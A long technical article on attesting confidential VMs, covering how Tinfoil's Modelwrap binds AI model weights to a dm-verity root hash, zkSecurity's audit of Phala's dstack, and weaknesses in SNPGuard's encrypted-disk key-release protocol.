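The UKI behaved as its designers intended. In July 2022 Lennart Poettering, a founder of systemd, explained on a Fedora mailing list that a UKI fixes its command line when Secure Boot is on, and that anyone who wants to override it should turn Secure Boot off. This makes sense on a laptop, where the person changing the firmware settings is usually the owner trying to repair the machine. But it is a flaw in an attestable image, which has to be secure against anyone who can change those settings.

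A verifier who relies on a root hash therefore has to check every register through which the command line can change. For a UKI, systemd's manual lists several routes besides the boot variable:

- Add-on files stored beside the UKI can append options to its command line. These go into PCR12. With Secure Boot on, the UKI loads only signed add-ons, but they can still change the command line, so an owner who signs any should check PCR12 as well as PCR7.
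- One UKI can contain several profiles, each with a different command line. PCR4 covers the whole file and is the same for all of them. The number of the chosen profile goes into PCR12, unless it is profile zero, the default.
- System extensions, which add software to the initramfs, go into PCR13. They don't alter the command line, but they could alter the program that reads it. The manual advises using signed extensions, and an image that uses none could reasonably require PCR13 to be zero too.

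PCR11 has the same blind spot as PCR4, so a verifier who uses it also needs PCR12 or an enforced Secure Boot policy.

As with SNPGuard, the root hash protects the disk only if nothing can make the initramfs ignore it. An initramfs that offers no option to ignore the hash is probably not enough, since the kernel and many other programs also read the command line. The abstract of *Kernel command line and UKI*, a 2023 talk at the All Systems Go! conference, mentions an option that starts a command shell in place of the operating system's first program, and warns that such options can undo the benefits of Secure Boot and the TPM. The verifier therefore needs to know the complete command line that the kernel received, even if the initramfs is strict.

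## Tinfoil's Modelwrap: bringing model weights under the measurement

The company Tinfoil runs AI models for customers inside confidential VMs, on both SEV-SNP and TDX machines. Its open-source tool Modelwrap binds every byte of a model's weights to a dm-verity root hash, and the launch measurement covers that hash. SNPGuard and Amazon's attestable images do the same for an operating system.

Customers who pay a provider to run an open model benefit most, since the provider can serve a different model under the same name. Tinfoil (2026) gives the example of a provider that quietly switches to a quantized copy, which stores each weight in fewer bits and so is cheaper to run but often less accurate. People report that the same model scores differently at different providers. An honest configuration mistake could cause this as easily as a deliberate switch, and customers can't tell which it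 was from test scores alone.

### Why the weights get their own volume

Tinfoil puts the weights on a separate read-only disk because most of the VM image is the same whichever model it serves. It can then maintain one image and attach a different weights volume for each model. The alternative was to put the weights in the root filesystem, where one root hash would cover both the operating system and the model.

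An operating system needs regular security updates, whereas a published version of a model never changes. If both were in one image, every operating system update would produce a new image of perhaps hundreds of gigabytes for each model, and an auditor would have to check the weights again each time. With separate root hashes, an auditor who has checked a model doesn't need to check it again until its hash changes.

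Weights are also an easier case for dm-verity than a root disk, because a server only reads them. Programs normally write to parts of a root disk, so SNPGuard copies some directories into memory.

### From a published model to a root hash

Developers publish most open models on Hugging Face, a website that keeps each model in a repository with a record of every version. Each version, or commit, has its own identifier. Modelwrap takes the repository's name together with a commit, because the name alone would refer to whatever version was newest that day. It then builds the volume as follows:

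1. It downloads the files, compares them with Hugging Face's checksums and puts the directory into a standard layout.
2. It writes the files into an image in EROFS, the read-only format that Amazon's attestable images also use.
3. It builds a dm-verity hash tree over the image, with SHA-256 and 4,096-byte blocks.
4. It stores the image and the tree in a single file. A small text file beside it records the root hash, the position where the hash area starts and an identifier.

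Tinfoil illustrates the scale with 140 GB of weights. It explains the tree as if each step combined two hashes, but the real tree packs 128 into each block, as SNPGuard's does:

| Level | Number of 4,096-byte blocks |
|---|---|
| Weights | 34,179,688 |
| Lowest hash level | 267,029 |
| Next level | 2,087 |
| Next level | 17 |
| Top block | 1 |

The four hash levels contain 269,134 blocks, or 1.10 GB, which is 0.79% of the weights' size. Tinfoil measured about 0.8% on its own models.

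Different versions of a filesystem tool can arrange the same files differently, which would change the root hash. Modelwrap therefore runs inside a fixed container image by default. Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) lists the exact versions of the EROFS and dm-verity tools in that image, which come from a dated archive of Debian packages. Modelwrap also derives the salt and disk identifiers from the model's name and commit, so they don't vary between builds.

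Tinfoil's *Model weights* describes numbered "pack schemas", each a frozen specification of the file layout and the filesystem tools. The commit and the schema number together determine the root hash. As these tools go out of date, Tinfoil can adopt newer ones under a new schema number, and anyone can still rebuild an old volume under its original number.

Customers can run Modelwrap themselves or have Tinfoil prepare the volume on one of its GPU hosts. The second option is convenient, but it uses a host that the design treats as untrusted. The VM later checks that the disk matches the root hash, but it doesn't check that the root hash came from the named commit. A customer who copies the host's root hash without rebuilding the volume is therefore trusting the host to have packed the right model.

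### From the root hash to the launch measurement

Tinfoil's February 2026 post describes putting the root hash directly on the kernel command line. In Tinfoil's later documentation, the root hash goes into a configuration file, tinfoil-config.yml, which the operator keeps in a public GitHub repository, and the file's SHA-256 hash goes on the command line.

For example, the documentation includes a configuration for Gemma 4 31B, an open model from Google. One line gives the Hugging Face repository and commit. The next gives a reference made up of the root hash, the byte offset where the hash area starts (62,578,683,904), and an identifier. The file also specifies the version of the VM image, the numbers of processors and GPUs, the container image of the inference server, and the command that starts the server.

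According to Tinfoil, a VM then starts like this:

1. The processor measures the firmware, kernel, initramfs and command line, so the launch measurement covers the hash of the configuration file.
2. Software in the VM hashes the configuration file on its disk and compares the result with the value on the command line.
3. It takes the root hash from the file, opens the weights volume through dm-verity and mounts it read-only, in a directory whose name contains the root hash.
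4. It starts the inference server, vLLM, with a command that points to this directory.

If the host changes one weight on the disk, the block containing it no longer matches the root hash, so the read fails. If the host also replaces the root hash in the configuration file, the file no longer matches its own hash on the command line. Replacing that hash changes the launch measurement, which a verifier can see.

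The extra step lets one short hash cover the server's settings as well as its weights. It also adds a comparison in step 2 that has to work correctly, but its code is part of the measured image and an auditor can read it.

vLLM is a widely used open-source program, and Tinfoil runs it unmodified. It reads the weights as ordinary files while the kernel does the checking, so Tinfoil has no version of its own for users to audit. dm-verity's default response to a bad block, a failed read, is probably strict enough here, since a server can hardly run a model with some of the weights missing.

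### Tree settings that the host cannot choose

dm-verity tools normally read the tree's settings from a header on the host's disk, the superblock, which the root hash does not cover. Modelwrap removed this dependence in version 0.2.1, dated 17 July 2026. The previous version, in Tinfoil's *Modelwrap* (2026) of 10 June, already specified the hash function and block sizes when it built a volume. The July version added functions that let the VM open the volume without reading the superblock at all. The hash function, format and block sizes are constants in the program, and the other settings follow from the measured configuration file:

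- The number of data blocks is the position of the hash area divided by 4,096. For Gemma this is 62,578,683,904 / 4,096 = 15,277,999.
- The tree starts one block after that position, because Modelwrap still writes a superblock there and the VM skips it.
- The salt is the SHA-256 hash of the model's name and commit.

The host therefore can't misstate the size of the data. The change also protects against bugs in the code that reads superblocks, because that code no longer receives anything from the host's disk. Deriving the salt adds little security, since a wrong salt would only make the hashes fail to match, but otherwise the VM would still have to read the salt from the superblock.

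### What the checks cost

All the performance figures here come from Tinfoil, which sells the service. It timed the building of volumes for three models:

| Model | Size | Build time |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 549 MB | 5 seconds |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 183 GB | 4 minutes 5 seconds |
| Kimi K2 | 554 GB | 13 minutes 25 seconds |

The two large models took roughly a second and a half per gigabyte, most of it spent writing the image and computing hashes. Tinfoil does this once for each version of a model.

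The slowdown at startup matters more. Tinfoil found that cold reads, in which the VM has to read every block from the disk and check it, took about 80% longer with dm-verity on a fast solid-state drive. A model that would otherwise load in one minute would take about 1 minute 48 seconds. The throughput that Sommer and colleagues measured implies that reads take about 160% longer, though on a different machine. The relative slowdown should be smaller on slow disks, where the VM spends more of its time waiting for data.

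Tinfoil, which was planning to adopt Linux 6.19, reports that it improves cold reads through dm-verity by roughly 35%. The 80% penalty would fall to about 33% if that means 35% more data per second, or to about 17% if it means 35% less time. dm-verity does not slow the model's answers once the weights are in GPU memory, because the server no longer reads them from the disk.

### What a customer can check

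Anyone can check the weights of a public model by taking the commit and schema number from the configuration file, running Modelwrap and comparing the root hash. For the Gemma example this means downloading about 63 GB, which is a lot of work for one user but easy for an auditor. One check is enough as long as the service keeps using that root hash.

An ordinary customer connects to a router, a program in its own confidential VM that forwards each request to a VM with the requested model. The customer's software verifies the router, and the router verifies the model's VM. The router's code contains a fixed list of each model's GitHub repository. For every release, GitHub's build service computes the expected measurement and publishes it through Sigstore, a public system for signing and logging software. The router compares the VM's attestation report with this measurement and forwards nothing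 if they differ.

The router looks up the latest release of the model's repository, so Tinfoil can change the weights behind a name by publishing a new release, and customers' software will keep working without a warning. Tinfoil can't do this secretly, because the change leaves a permanent public record. But an ordinary customer is assured only that the weights match a published release, which may not be the one used last week.

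A customer can query the router for the release it has verified for each model, then look up that release's configuration. Tinfoil also has a beta feature that lets customers' software accept only one exact release. If a customer used this feature on the router, the model weights could still change, because the router would still look up each model's latest release. If a customer sets the model's name to "auto", the router also selects which model answers.

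### Private weights

A company that doesn't publish its model can build a volume from its own files and reveal only the root hash. Modelwrap can use a hash of the directory's contents in place of a Hugging Face commit. Users can then tell whether the weights have changed since an earlier release, but not what the weights are or whether they match the company's description. To find that out, someone with access to the files has to rebuild the volume.

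If the volume is unencrypted, the host can still copy the weights. Modelwrap's encrypted variant therefore puts dm-crypt beneath dm-verity, building the image and hash tree as usual and then encrypting both with AES-XTS. The VM decrypts each block it reads and checks the result against the tree. AES-XTS has no check value to reveal tampering, but dm-verity rejects any sector that the host has altered. It also rejects an older version of the model, because the root hash differs.

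The owner holds a 64-byte master key, from which Modelwrap derives a different disk key for each volume:

disk key = HKDF-SHA256(master key; salt = root hash and disk identifier; fixed label)

HKDF is a standard method for deriving one key from another. Separate keys are useful because, under a given key, AES-XTS turns the same data at the same position into the same ciphertext. If two versions of a model shared a disk key, the host could compare the encrypted disks and see which blocks were identical.

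The software in the VM derives the disk key the same way, starting from the master key. A VM that holds the master key could in principle derive the disk key of every other model the owner has packed with that key. An owner with several valuable models would do better to give each its own master key.

The published root hash also reveals a little about the unencrypted files, because Modelwrap computes it from them. Users who suspect that a "proprietary" model is only a renamed public one, and who know the name and revision that went into the salt, could pack the public model with the same name and revision and compare the root hashes. A match would be conclusive, but a mismatch would show very little, since changing a single byte changes the hash.

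Other designs mainly keep the owner's weights secret. NVIDIA's *CVM Image and Model Lifecycle* describes weights that stay encrypted outside the VM, either as files in its image or on encrypted storage, with keys that depend on the boot measurements. In Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing*, the weights are in an encrypted container image, and the model's owner releases the key after checking the VM. Red Hat also wants the end user to verify that the VM will run the approved model. For that, something in the measured software must identify the weights, as the root hash does in Modelwrap.

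Private weights with a public hash could also be useful for audits. AI companies are reluctant to give outside auditors full access to their models, partly because the weights might leak. *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) proposes running the auditor's tests on the company's weights inside a confidential VM that uses software both have approved and releases only the results.

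They write that the auditor then knows it is testing the correct weights. This is true only if the auditor has an independent reason to think the root hash is the right one, since a company could pack a better-behaved model for the audit. The best evidence would be the same root hash in the measured configuration of the company's public service, which would tie the audited model to the one customers use.

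Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, tried such an audit on Tinfoil's system. It ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion parameters, on eight GPUs and used a tool to record the model's internal activity. Confidential computing slowed the audit by 33–38%, compared with about 7% for GLM-5.1 in normal use. Nearly all the extra slowdown arose because the tool turns off an optimisation in vLLM, which makes the processor and GPUs exchange many more messages over their encrypted link, a stage that does not involve dm-verity.

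### Signed files and single images

A simpler way to protect weights is for the publisher to sign the files and the provider to check the signature after downloading them. Sigstore has a tool for this. Tinfoil objects that a hostile hypervisor can change the disk after the check but before the server reads the weights. dm-verity's check_at_most_once option has a similar weakness.

A signature check would be enough if the VM copied the files into protected memory, checked them there and loaded the model from that copy. For Kimi K2, the copy would take 554 GB of memory. The VM could instead copy, check and load the files one at a time, but that would require changing the server's loading code, which dm-verity makes unnecessary.

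Signatures have the advantage of identifying the publisher, while a root hash identifies only the bytes. But a signature alone would let the host substitute any older version that the publisher had signed. Signatures and root hashes work well together if whoever builds the volume checks the publisher's signature first.

Linux also offers fs-verity, which builds a hash tree for each file and checks every read against it. The Linux kernel documentation page *fs-verity* lists support in ext4, f2fs and btrfs, but not in EROFS. With fs-verity, a provider could skip building a disk image. But fs-verity protects only the contents of files, so the VM would need a trusted list of file names and hashes, and would still have to parse a filesystem whose structure the host could alter. dm-verity also protects the structure, which seems worth the few minutes it takes to build an image.

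Confer, an AI chat service, uses a single verified image. openinertia's *Confer Image*, a copy of the project's code repository, describes a reproducible root filesystem whose root hash is on the measured command line. The description lists Ubuntu, NVIDIA's drivers, vLLM and the Java software for Confer's proxy, but neither model weights nor a separate volume for them, so it is unclear whether Confer's attestation covers the model. The root hash protects the weights if they are in the root filesystem, but if the VM loads them from elsewhere, they are protected only if software in the image compares them with a fixed hash.

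The same question applies to COCOON, whose root disk is much like SNPGuard's. COCOON leaves some settings unmeasured on the grounds that they can't affect the correctness of the computation, and these include the addresses from which its VMs download models. For those addresses, this holds only if the measured part of the system checks each download, because otherwise whoever sets the address chooses the model.

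### What the server does with the weights

Modelwrap guarantees which bytes the server reads from the weights volume, but not that the server uses them to answer. According to Tinfoil's *Configuration reference*, the configuration file must be public and must identify the server's container image by its hash, but the image can be private. Outsiders can then confirm that the image hasn't changed, but they can't examine it. A server in a private image could ignore the verified volume and answer with another model stored in that image. The model name in the service's replies doesn't show which model answered, because the operator sets that name in the server's command.

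This is much less of a concern with an unmodified public copy of vLLM, because anyone can see that the command points to the verified directory. The command also matters for the problems that led Tinfoil to build Modelwrap. One was that a provider might reduce the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once. The context window is a server setting, so reducing it leaves the weights and their root hash unchanged. A server can also quantize weights as it loads them. A user can rule out such changes only by reading the rest of the configuration file.

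Even the configuration file does not fix every setting. An operator can set an environment variable's value in the file, so that the measurement covers it, or list only the variable's name and supply the value separately for each VM. Passwords and other secrets also arrive separately. An auditor should therefore check whether any variable without a value in the file could change how the server treats the model. The file can also give one container administrative control of the entire VM, and whoever controls that container could interfere with the server after startup.

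The VM then copies the weights from its memory to the GPU, where dm-verity no longer applies. Tinfoil's VM checks each GPU's attestation during startup and stops if the check fails. On machines with several H100 or H200 GPUs, however, the GPUs exchange data over NVLink without encryption, and Tinfoil requires the operator to allow this explicitly in the configuration file.

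## dstack: software and settings loaded after the verified root

Tinfoil's measured command line fixes a configuration file, which in turn fixes the weights and the inference server. dstack, an open-source system from the company Phala, runs containers (applications packaged with the files they need) in confidential VMs. A dstack VM loads its application and settings only after its operating system has started, so the root hash covers neither. *Audit of dstack* (2025), by zkSecurity, a security firm that Phala hired, describes several ways this could let a hostile party change what the VM ran while the root hash stayed correct.

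### From the root hash to the application

Every dstack customer can use the same operating system image. As Zhou, Wang and Yin point out in *Dstack* (2025), an auditor can then review the application without reviewing the whole system again. On Intel TDX, a VM starts like this:

1. The TDX module measures the firmware into MRTD. The firmware records the VM's hardware configuration in RTMR0 and the kernel in RTMR1.
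2. The kernel command line, which contains the root hash, goes into RTMR2.
3. The initramfs mounts the root filesystem read-only through dm-verity.
4. A setup program on the root filesystem copies the customer's files from a folder that the host shares with the VM. It hashes the most important one, app-compose.json, and extends RTMR3 with the result.
5. The VM requests its keys, usually from dstack's key service, and unlocks an encrypted data disk, which had a separate flaw in its header.
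6. The VM runs any pre-launch script in app-compose.json. Docker, the software that manages the containers, then downloads and starts them.

zkSecurity places the initramfs in RTMR1, whereas *Computing Measurements*, a guide for verifiers, places it in RTMR2. The difference doesn't matter to someone who compares both registers with values calculated from the published image.

The file app-compose.json lists the containers and their settings, and includes the pre-launch script. Its SHA-256 hash is called the compose hash. The VM records this hash in RTMR3, along with identifiers for the application and for itself, and keeps a log of these events. As Phala's *Verify Your Application* explains, a verifier replays the log with the usual extend rule and compares the result with RTMR3 in the attestation report. If they match, the compose hash in the log is the one the VM recorded, and the verifier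 can compare it with a hash of the published file.

The VM extends RTMR3 before it requests any keys, so the key service can see which application will receive them.

### What the auditors found

Two consultants from zkSecurity examined dstack between 26 May and 13 June 2025. Their report has 14 findings (one high, seven medium, four low and two informational), although Phala's *dstack Security Audit* gives the total as 12.

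The high-severity finding was that dstack used the one of the OVMF firmware's two TDX configurations that assumes the host is trusted. A verifier could have confirmed that MRTD matched the expected firmware without learning that this firmware wasn't built to resist a hostile host. zkSecurity recommended the configuration designed for that case, and the developers switched to it.

Some of the other findings were about the library that checks attestation reports, which had problems such as not checking for revoked certificates. The findings below are about what the measurements cover, or what a VM with correct measurements might still do.

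### Container images named by a tag

Docker downloads each container's files as an image from a server called a registry. The compose file can name an image by a tag, such as "latest", or by a digest, which is a SHA-256 hash. The registry can point a tag at a different image at any time.

zkSecurity rated this a medium-severity problem because RTMR3 covered the compose file but not the images that Docker downloaded. Anyone able to overwrite the image behind a tag could change the application, and the next boot would still produce a valid attestation report with the same compose hash.

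The getting-started example in dstack's README for the 0.5 releases is a useful case. It runs a language model with vLLM, and two of its lines are:

```yaml
image: vllm/vllm-openai:latest
command: --model Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct
```

Suppose a user checks the VM on Monday, the publisher moves the "latest" tag to a new image on Wednesday, and the VM restarts and downloads that image on Thursday. If the user checks again on Friday, RTMR3 is the same as before. From either report, the user can tell that the VM requested an image with this name, but not which image it received. Downloading "latest" wouldn't identify that image, since the registry might send the user a different one.

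Now suppose the operator replaces the tag with a digest:

```yaml
image: vllm/vllm-openai@sha256:[64 hexadecimal digits]
command: --model Qwen/Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct
```

The digest is the hash of a short list containing the hash of each part of the image. Docker checks what it downloads against these hashes, so the registry can withhold the image but can't substitute a different one. If the compose hash matches this file, the user knows which vLLM image the VM was configured to run. Updating vLLM requires changing the file, which also changes RTMR3.

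The user has to read the file to see whether the operator used a tag, because a matching compose hash is equally valid for both versions.

Even the version with a digest fixes only the server's code, not the model weights. Its second line names a model on Hugging Face without a commit or hash, and vLLM downloads the weights when it starts. The operator could fix this by putting the weights in the container image, which the digest covers, or in a dm-verity volume like Tinfoil's. In general, whenever a VM loads something new, it must check the new item against a hash contained in something it has already measured. Otherwise attestation coverage ends at that point, however many earlier stages the VM verified.

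zkSecurity's preferred remedy was to measure the image digests directly. As an immediate defence, it suggested that dstack reject any compose file with an image that lacked a digest. The developers agreed to make digests mandatory for production in their documentation and official examples. This is weaker than rejecting the file, because it relies on operators to follow the rule and verifiers to notice when they don't. Some operators do follow it: Lit Protocol, which runs its service on dstack, uses digests for all four of its images.

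### Settings that the host supplies

The shared folder in step 4 contains five files. At the time of the audit, RTMR3 covered two of them:

| File | Contents | In RTMR3? |
|---|---|---|
| app-compose.json | Containers, pre-launch script, permitted environment variables | Yes |
| .instance-info | Identifiers of the application and the VM | Yes |
| .sys-config.json | Addresses of the key service, gateway and registry, among others | No |
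| .user-config | Optional settings for the application | No |
| .encrypted-env | Encrypted values of environment variables, such as passwords | No |

The host can edit all five before the VM starts. zkSecurity rated the lack of measurement for .sys-config.json and .user-config as low severity and recommended adding both to RTMR3. The developers instead published an explanation of why the other files didn't need to be measured.

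Their position on .sys-config.json seems reasonable if something else checks what each address leads to. A false registry address can't change an image that the compose file names by digest. If the file uses a tag instead, a host that controls the address may be able to choose the application, so their position depends on the rule about digests. A false key service address might lead the VM to the wrong keys, but Phala now lists the key provider among the events in RTMR3, so a verifier can see which one the VM used.

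The case for leaving out .user-config looks weaker, because its effect depends on how the application uses it. According to Phala's current documentation, a VM's stored user configuration can include SSH keys. These probably matter only on development images, since the production image that zkSecurity examined had no SSH server. But if a developer puts anything important in this file, the application should authenticate it.

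The encrypted environment variables also had a medium-severity problem. The host can't read them, but it could replace the file with one containing different values, because anyone can obtain the public key used to encrypt them. It could change only variables whose names appear in app-compose.json, which the compose hash covers. That list is also worth reading, because a malicious developer could permit variables such as PATH, which change how the VM's own start-up scripts behave.

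zkSecurity suggested signing the encrypted file or having each application check its values. The developers expanded their security guide and planned a "launch token". Phala's *Provision CVM* now describes one, a secret of at least 32 bytes that the VM must have on every boot. The compose file contains the token's hash, and the VM refuses to start if the token doesn't match. However, according to Phala, both Phala Cloud and the operator of the machine can read the token. It therefore stops outsiders who have copied a public compose file, but doesn't seem to solve the original problem of a hostile host.

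The VM also copied these files unsafely, a flaw that zkSecurity rated medium severity. If the host replaced a settings file with a symbolic link (a pointer to another file), the setup program followed the link inside the VM, so the host could make it copy some of the VM's own memory in place of the settings. The copy stayed inside the VM, which had not yet received its keys, and the boot would probably fail, but fragments of the memory might reach the host through error messages. zkSecurity recommended rejecting links with a check that the host couldn't defeat by changing the file midway, and the developers issued a fix.

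Measuring the settings would not have prevented this, because the copying happened before the measurement. dm-verity didn't prevent it either, because the published setup program on the verified root disk was already faulty, and dm-verity only checks that the disk's contents match what was published.

### A key service that ignored the compose hash

An application keeps its identifier when its developer updates it, because the new version needs the same keys to read the old version's data. The key service therefore has to check the compose hash to tell an approved update from an unapproved one.

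The key service in dstack's README setup had no policy for updates and returned an application's original keys whatever the compose hash was. A hostile host could add its own pre-launch script to app-compose.json, and the VM would run it with full administrative rights and access to the secrets. Adding the script changed both the compose hash and RTMR3, so the change was measured, but nothing compared these values with approved ones before releasing the keys.

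zkSecurity rated this medium and recommended that the default setup require a policy, or at least tell users clearly how to check the compose hash. It also suggested restricting what pre-launch scripts can do. The developers extended the documentation.

For production, dstack has a stricter arrangement in which each application has a smart contract, a program on a blockchain whose records anyone can inspect. According to Phala's documentation, the contract lists the compose hashes that may run under the application's identity and the machines that may host it. The key service gives keys only to listed versions. Zhou and colleagues describe an update in which developers submit the new hash and several people, such as auditors and community representatives, must sign before the contract accepts it.

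By default, the account that created the contract is its sole owner and can approve any hash. An owner who wants outside control has to transfer the contract to a group. The owner should also remove the hashes of versions with known flaws, because the host could otherwise start one of those versions and obtain the current keys.

### Login and guest-agent programs in the verified image

Two medium-severity findings concerned programs on the verified root disk itself. dstack builds a development image with login tools and a production image that is supposed to have none. But the production image still contained a program that offers a login prompt on the VM's console and another that sets up such prompts automatically.

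Neither program gave the host access by default, and zkSecurity knew of no direct way for the host to start a login prompt. But if another flaw let the host start one, the host might get an administrator's command line in a running VM without changing any measurement. zkSecurity recommended deleting both programs, and the developers hardened the image further in response.

The production image also included QEMU's guest agent, which lets a host read and write a VM's files and run commands in it. This is convenient on an ordinary VM, but on a confidential one it would give a hostile host complete control. The system was set to start the agent whenever the host attached a particular virtual device. Attaching the device at launch would change the measurements, and attaching it later failed only because dstack's virtual hardware had no suitable free slot. zkSecurity called this barrier brittle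 because a small change to the hardware configuration could remove it, and recommended keeping the agent only in the development image. The developers then removed the agent from the shared base.

These programs were part of the official image, so the root hash covered them and a verifier would have found every value correct. A matching hash proves that the image is the published one, but someone still has to examine its contents to decide whether it is safe.

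### dstack since the audit

The developers made their fixes in version 0.5.3 of the image. In January 2026 an outside researcher found further problems in how verifiers check dstack's reports. The worst, which Phala's *dstack Security Update* (2026) rates critical, was that the verification library didn't check the identity of the Intel component that signs attestation reports. The library might therefore have accepted a report from an unauthorised signer, and none of the register values in such a report could be trusted. Phala made the check mandatory and told dstack users to upgrade to version 0.5.6. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws.

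Phala's documentation now covers the 0.6 series. *Chain of Trust* requires a digest for every image, but the verification guide still tells verifiers to check for tags themselves, which suggests that the VM doesn't reject them. Newer versions also let the host store annotations for a VM, for example to choose which processor cores it uses. Phala warns that attestation doesn't cover these annotations, but leaving them out is safer than leaving out .user-config because they never enter the VM.

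Stricter checking can reject VMs after a legitimate software update. In May 2026 an update to OVMF increased the number of events in RTMR0 from 13 to 17, and the key service could no longer validate VMs with the new image. dstack's *Releases* shows that the developers had to publish a new version of the key service before it would accept those VMs.

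## SNPGuard's encrypted root: a disk key released after attestation

dstack's key service decides automatically whether a VM may have its keys. In SNPGuard's second workflow the owner makes that decision. The owner encrypts the root disk, and the VM cannot finish booting until the owner has checked its attestation report and sent the disk key. In return for the wait, the host cannot read the disk, the VM can write to it, and the image can contain secrets such as the SSH server's private keys.

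### The protocol

The owner runs a script that copies the root filesystem into an encrypted LUKS image and prompts for a passphrase. The kernel, initramfs and command line stay unencrypted because the VM needs them before it has any key. The launch measurement covers them, as in the dm-verity workflow.

The initramfs then starts a small server and waits for the owner. The protocol that Wilke and Scopelliti describe uses a Diffie-Hellman exchange, in which two parties send each other only public values and still arrive at the same secret. With g standing for a public starting value, it goes like this:

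1. The owner sends the VM a random number n.
2. The VM picks a secret number a and computes A = g^a. It requests a report with n and A in the 64 bytes that the VM can choose, and sends the report to the owner.
3. The owner checks AMD's signature, the launch measurement and n, along with the firmware version and the debugging setting.
4. The owner picks a secret number b, computes B = g^b and the shared secret A^b = g^(ab), and uses that secret to encrypt the disk key. The owner sends the encrypted key together with B.
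5. The VM computes the same secret as B^a = g^(ab) and decrypts the disk key.
6. The initramfs unlocks the root disk, mounts it and calls switch_root, a standard tool that removes the initramfs and starts the first program on the real root.

The host carries all these messages, but it can't feasibly compute g^(ab) from A and B. It also can't replace A with its own value, because the signed report contains A.

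*SEV-SNP Attestation* (2026), the design document for the separate program of the same name that IONOS uses, specifies SHA-512(n ‖ A) as the value of the report's 64-byte field, which the hash fills exactly. CCZoo's *Attested Boot with encrypted Intel TDVM OS Image* describes a similar boot for Intel TDX, where a script in the initramfs fetches the LUKS key from a server that first checks the VM's attestation.

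### Binding a key and binding contents

After step 3, the owner knows that a genuine AMD processor started a VM with the approved firmware, kernel, initramfs and command line, and that software in this VM holds the value a. If that software is the approved initramfs, the owner can safely release the disk key to it.

The attestation report doesn't describe the disk, which the VM hasn't opened yet. A later report wouldn't help on SEV-SNP, because the launch measurement doesn't change while the VM runs.

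Suppose a company has two root disks that open with the same passphrase. Disk 1 contains a chat server that deletes its users' prompts, and disk 2 contains a version that saves them. The company starts one VM from each, on the same machine and with the same boot files. In both cases the launch measurement is

M = F(firmware, kernel, initramfs, command line, virtual processors)

where F stands for AMD's hashing procedure. The disk is not an input, so both reports contain the same M. They differ only in values that would also differ between two starts of the same disk, such as n and A.

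A user who checks either report can tell that the VM started with an initramfs that waits for a key and unlocks a disk. If the chat server answers, some disk presumably opened. The user can't tell whether the server saves prompts. Using two different passphrases wouldn't help, since the passphrase isn't an input to M either.

The owner has a smaller version of the same problem. If two disks share a passphrase and the host attaches disk 2 when the owner meant to start disk 1, the owner's check succeeds and the passphrase opens the wrong disk. A separate passphrase for each disk would prevent this mix-up, but the user would learn nothing from it.

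The example is a deduction from AMD's definition of the measurement, but industry guidance is consistent with it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *3 Degrees of Confidential Computing* (2026) puts key release after attestation at the second of three levels of adoption. At that level, only a measured VM can decrypt the data, but the applications inside it are not measured, and many VMs may have the same measurement. The third level adds a measurement of the application.

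### Does the right key authenticate the owner?

In this protocol the VM identifies itself with a signed report, but the owner doesn't sign anything. Wilke and Scopelliti write that the owner "implicitly proves their authenticity" by providing the correct disk encryption key. This is true if the VM has the owner's disk, because only someone who knows the passphrase can open it, but the host chooses which disk the VM has.

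The following scenario comes from analysing the published protocol; Wilke and Scopelliti do not report it as an attack. Suppose the host attaches a disk that it encrypted itself, starts a VM with the owner's approved boot files, and plays the owner's role in the protocol. The initramfs can test the key only against the attached disk, which the key unlocks. The VM then runs the host's operating system under the approved launch measurement. Red Hat's *Confidential virtual machine storage attack scenarios* (2026) describes a similar attack on VMs that rely on a virtual TPM, in which the host replaces the root volume with a specially crafted operating system.

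The host hasn't learned the owner's passphrase, so the real disk is still secret. However, administrator-level software in a running SEV-SNP VM can request new reports, and these contain the same approved measurement. The host's operating system could therefore answer the real owner's n with a valid report containing its own A. The owner couldn't tell that the initramfs had already finished, and would send the disk key to the host's operating system. The lack of owner authentication threatens the secrecy of the disk as well as the trust of outsiders.

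SNPGuard's encrypted image keeps its original SSH keys, and Wilke and Scopelliti tell the owner to compare the key's fingerprint when logging in. This check would expose the host's system, because the host's disk wouldn't contain the matching private key. But by then the owner would already have sent the disk passphrase.

#### Pinning the owner's key

The obvious repair is to put the owner's public signing key on the measured command line and have the initramfs accept a disk key only in a message signed by the owner, with A and B covered by the signature. The host can't produce that signature, and replacing the owner's public key with its own would change the launch measurement.

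IONOS's program works similarly. Its initramfs contains the key server's address, a certificate for recognising the server, and a copy of the disk key that only the server can decrypt. The VM sends this copy with its attestation report, and the server decrypts it and re-encrypts it for that VM. The measurement covers all three items, and IONOS Cloud warns that changing the embedded server settings requires rebuilding the image.

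This would stop the host from posing as the owner, provided the VM decrypts the disk with the key it receives. (Forged LUKS2 headers broke that assumption in several systems in 2025.) It wouldn't distinguish disk 1 from disk 2, because the owner's signature would be valid for both.

#### Extending a register before the root starts

Alternatively, the initramfs could extend a runtime register just before it hands over control. The owner would then release the key only if the register still had its value from before the extension. Software on the host's disk can't restore that value, so it can't impersonate the initramfs. On SEV-SNP, this fix would require a trustworthy virtual TPM.

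The value recorded in the register determines how much an outsider can learn. A fixed marker shows only that the root has started. According to slides from FOSDEM, an open-source developer conference, systemd already measures a value derived from the LUKS volume key into PCR 15. The volume key is the random key that encrypts the data, and the passphrase only unlocks it, so two disks that the owner encrypted separately would normally give different values even with the same passphrase. But if disk 2 began as a copy of the encrypted disk 1, both have the same volume key, and the value can't show that disk 2's contents have changed.

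The table compares these repairs, assuming that the disk encryption itself is sound. Its entries are deductions from the designs, not test results.

| Addition to the protocol | Can the host run its own disk under accepted measurements? | Can that disk's software obtain the owner's key? | Does the report identify the contents? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | No |
| Owner's signing key on the measured command line | No | No | No |
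| Register extended with a fixed marker | Yes | No | No |
| Register extended with a value derived from the volume key | No, if the verifier knows the expected value | No | No, only the key |
| dm-verity root hash on the measured command line | No | No | Yes |

If an owner only wants to keep a disk secret, pinning the owner's key seems the better choice, since it works on SEV-SNP without a virtual TPM. If a service's users need to know what it runs, only the option in the last row is enough.

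### What encryption leaves unauthenticated

Even the owner can't conclude from a successful unlock that the disk still holds what they wrote. With dm-crypt's usual mode, AES-XTS, the VM divides each sector into 16-byte blocks and encrypts them separately:

C_j = E(P_j ⊕ T_j) ⊕ T_j

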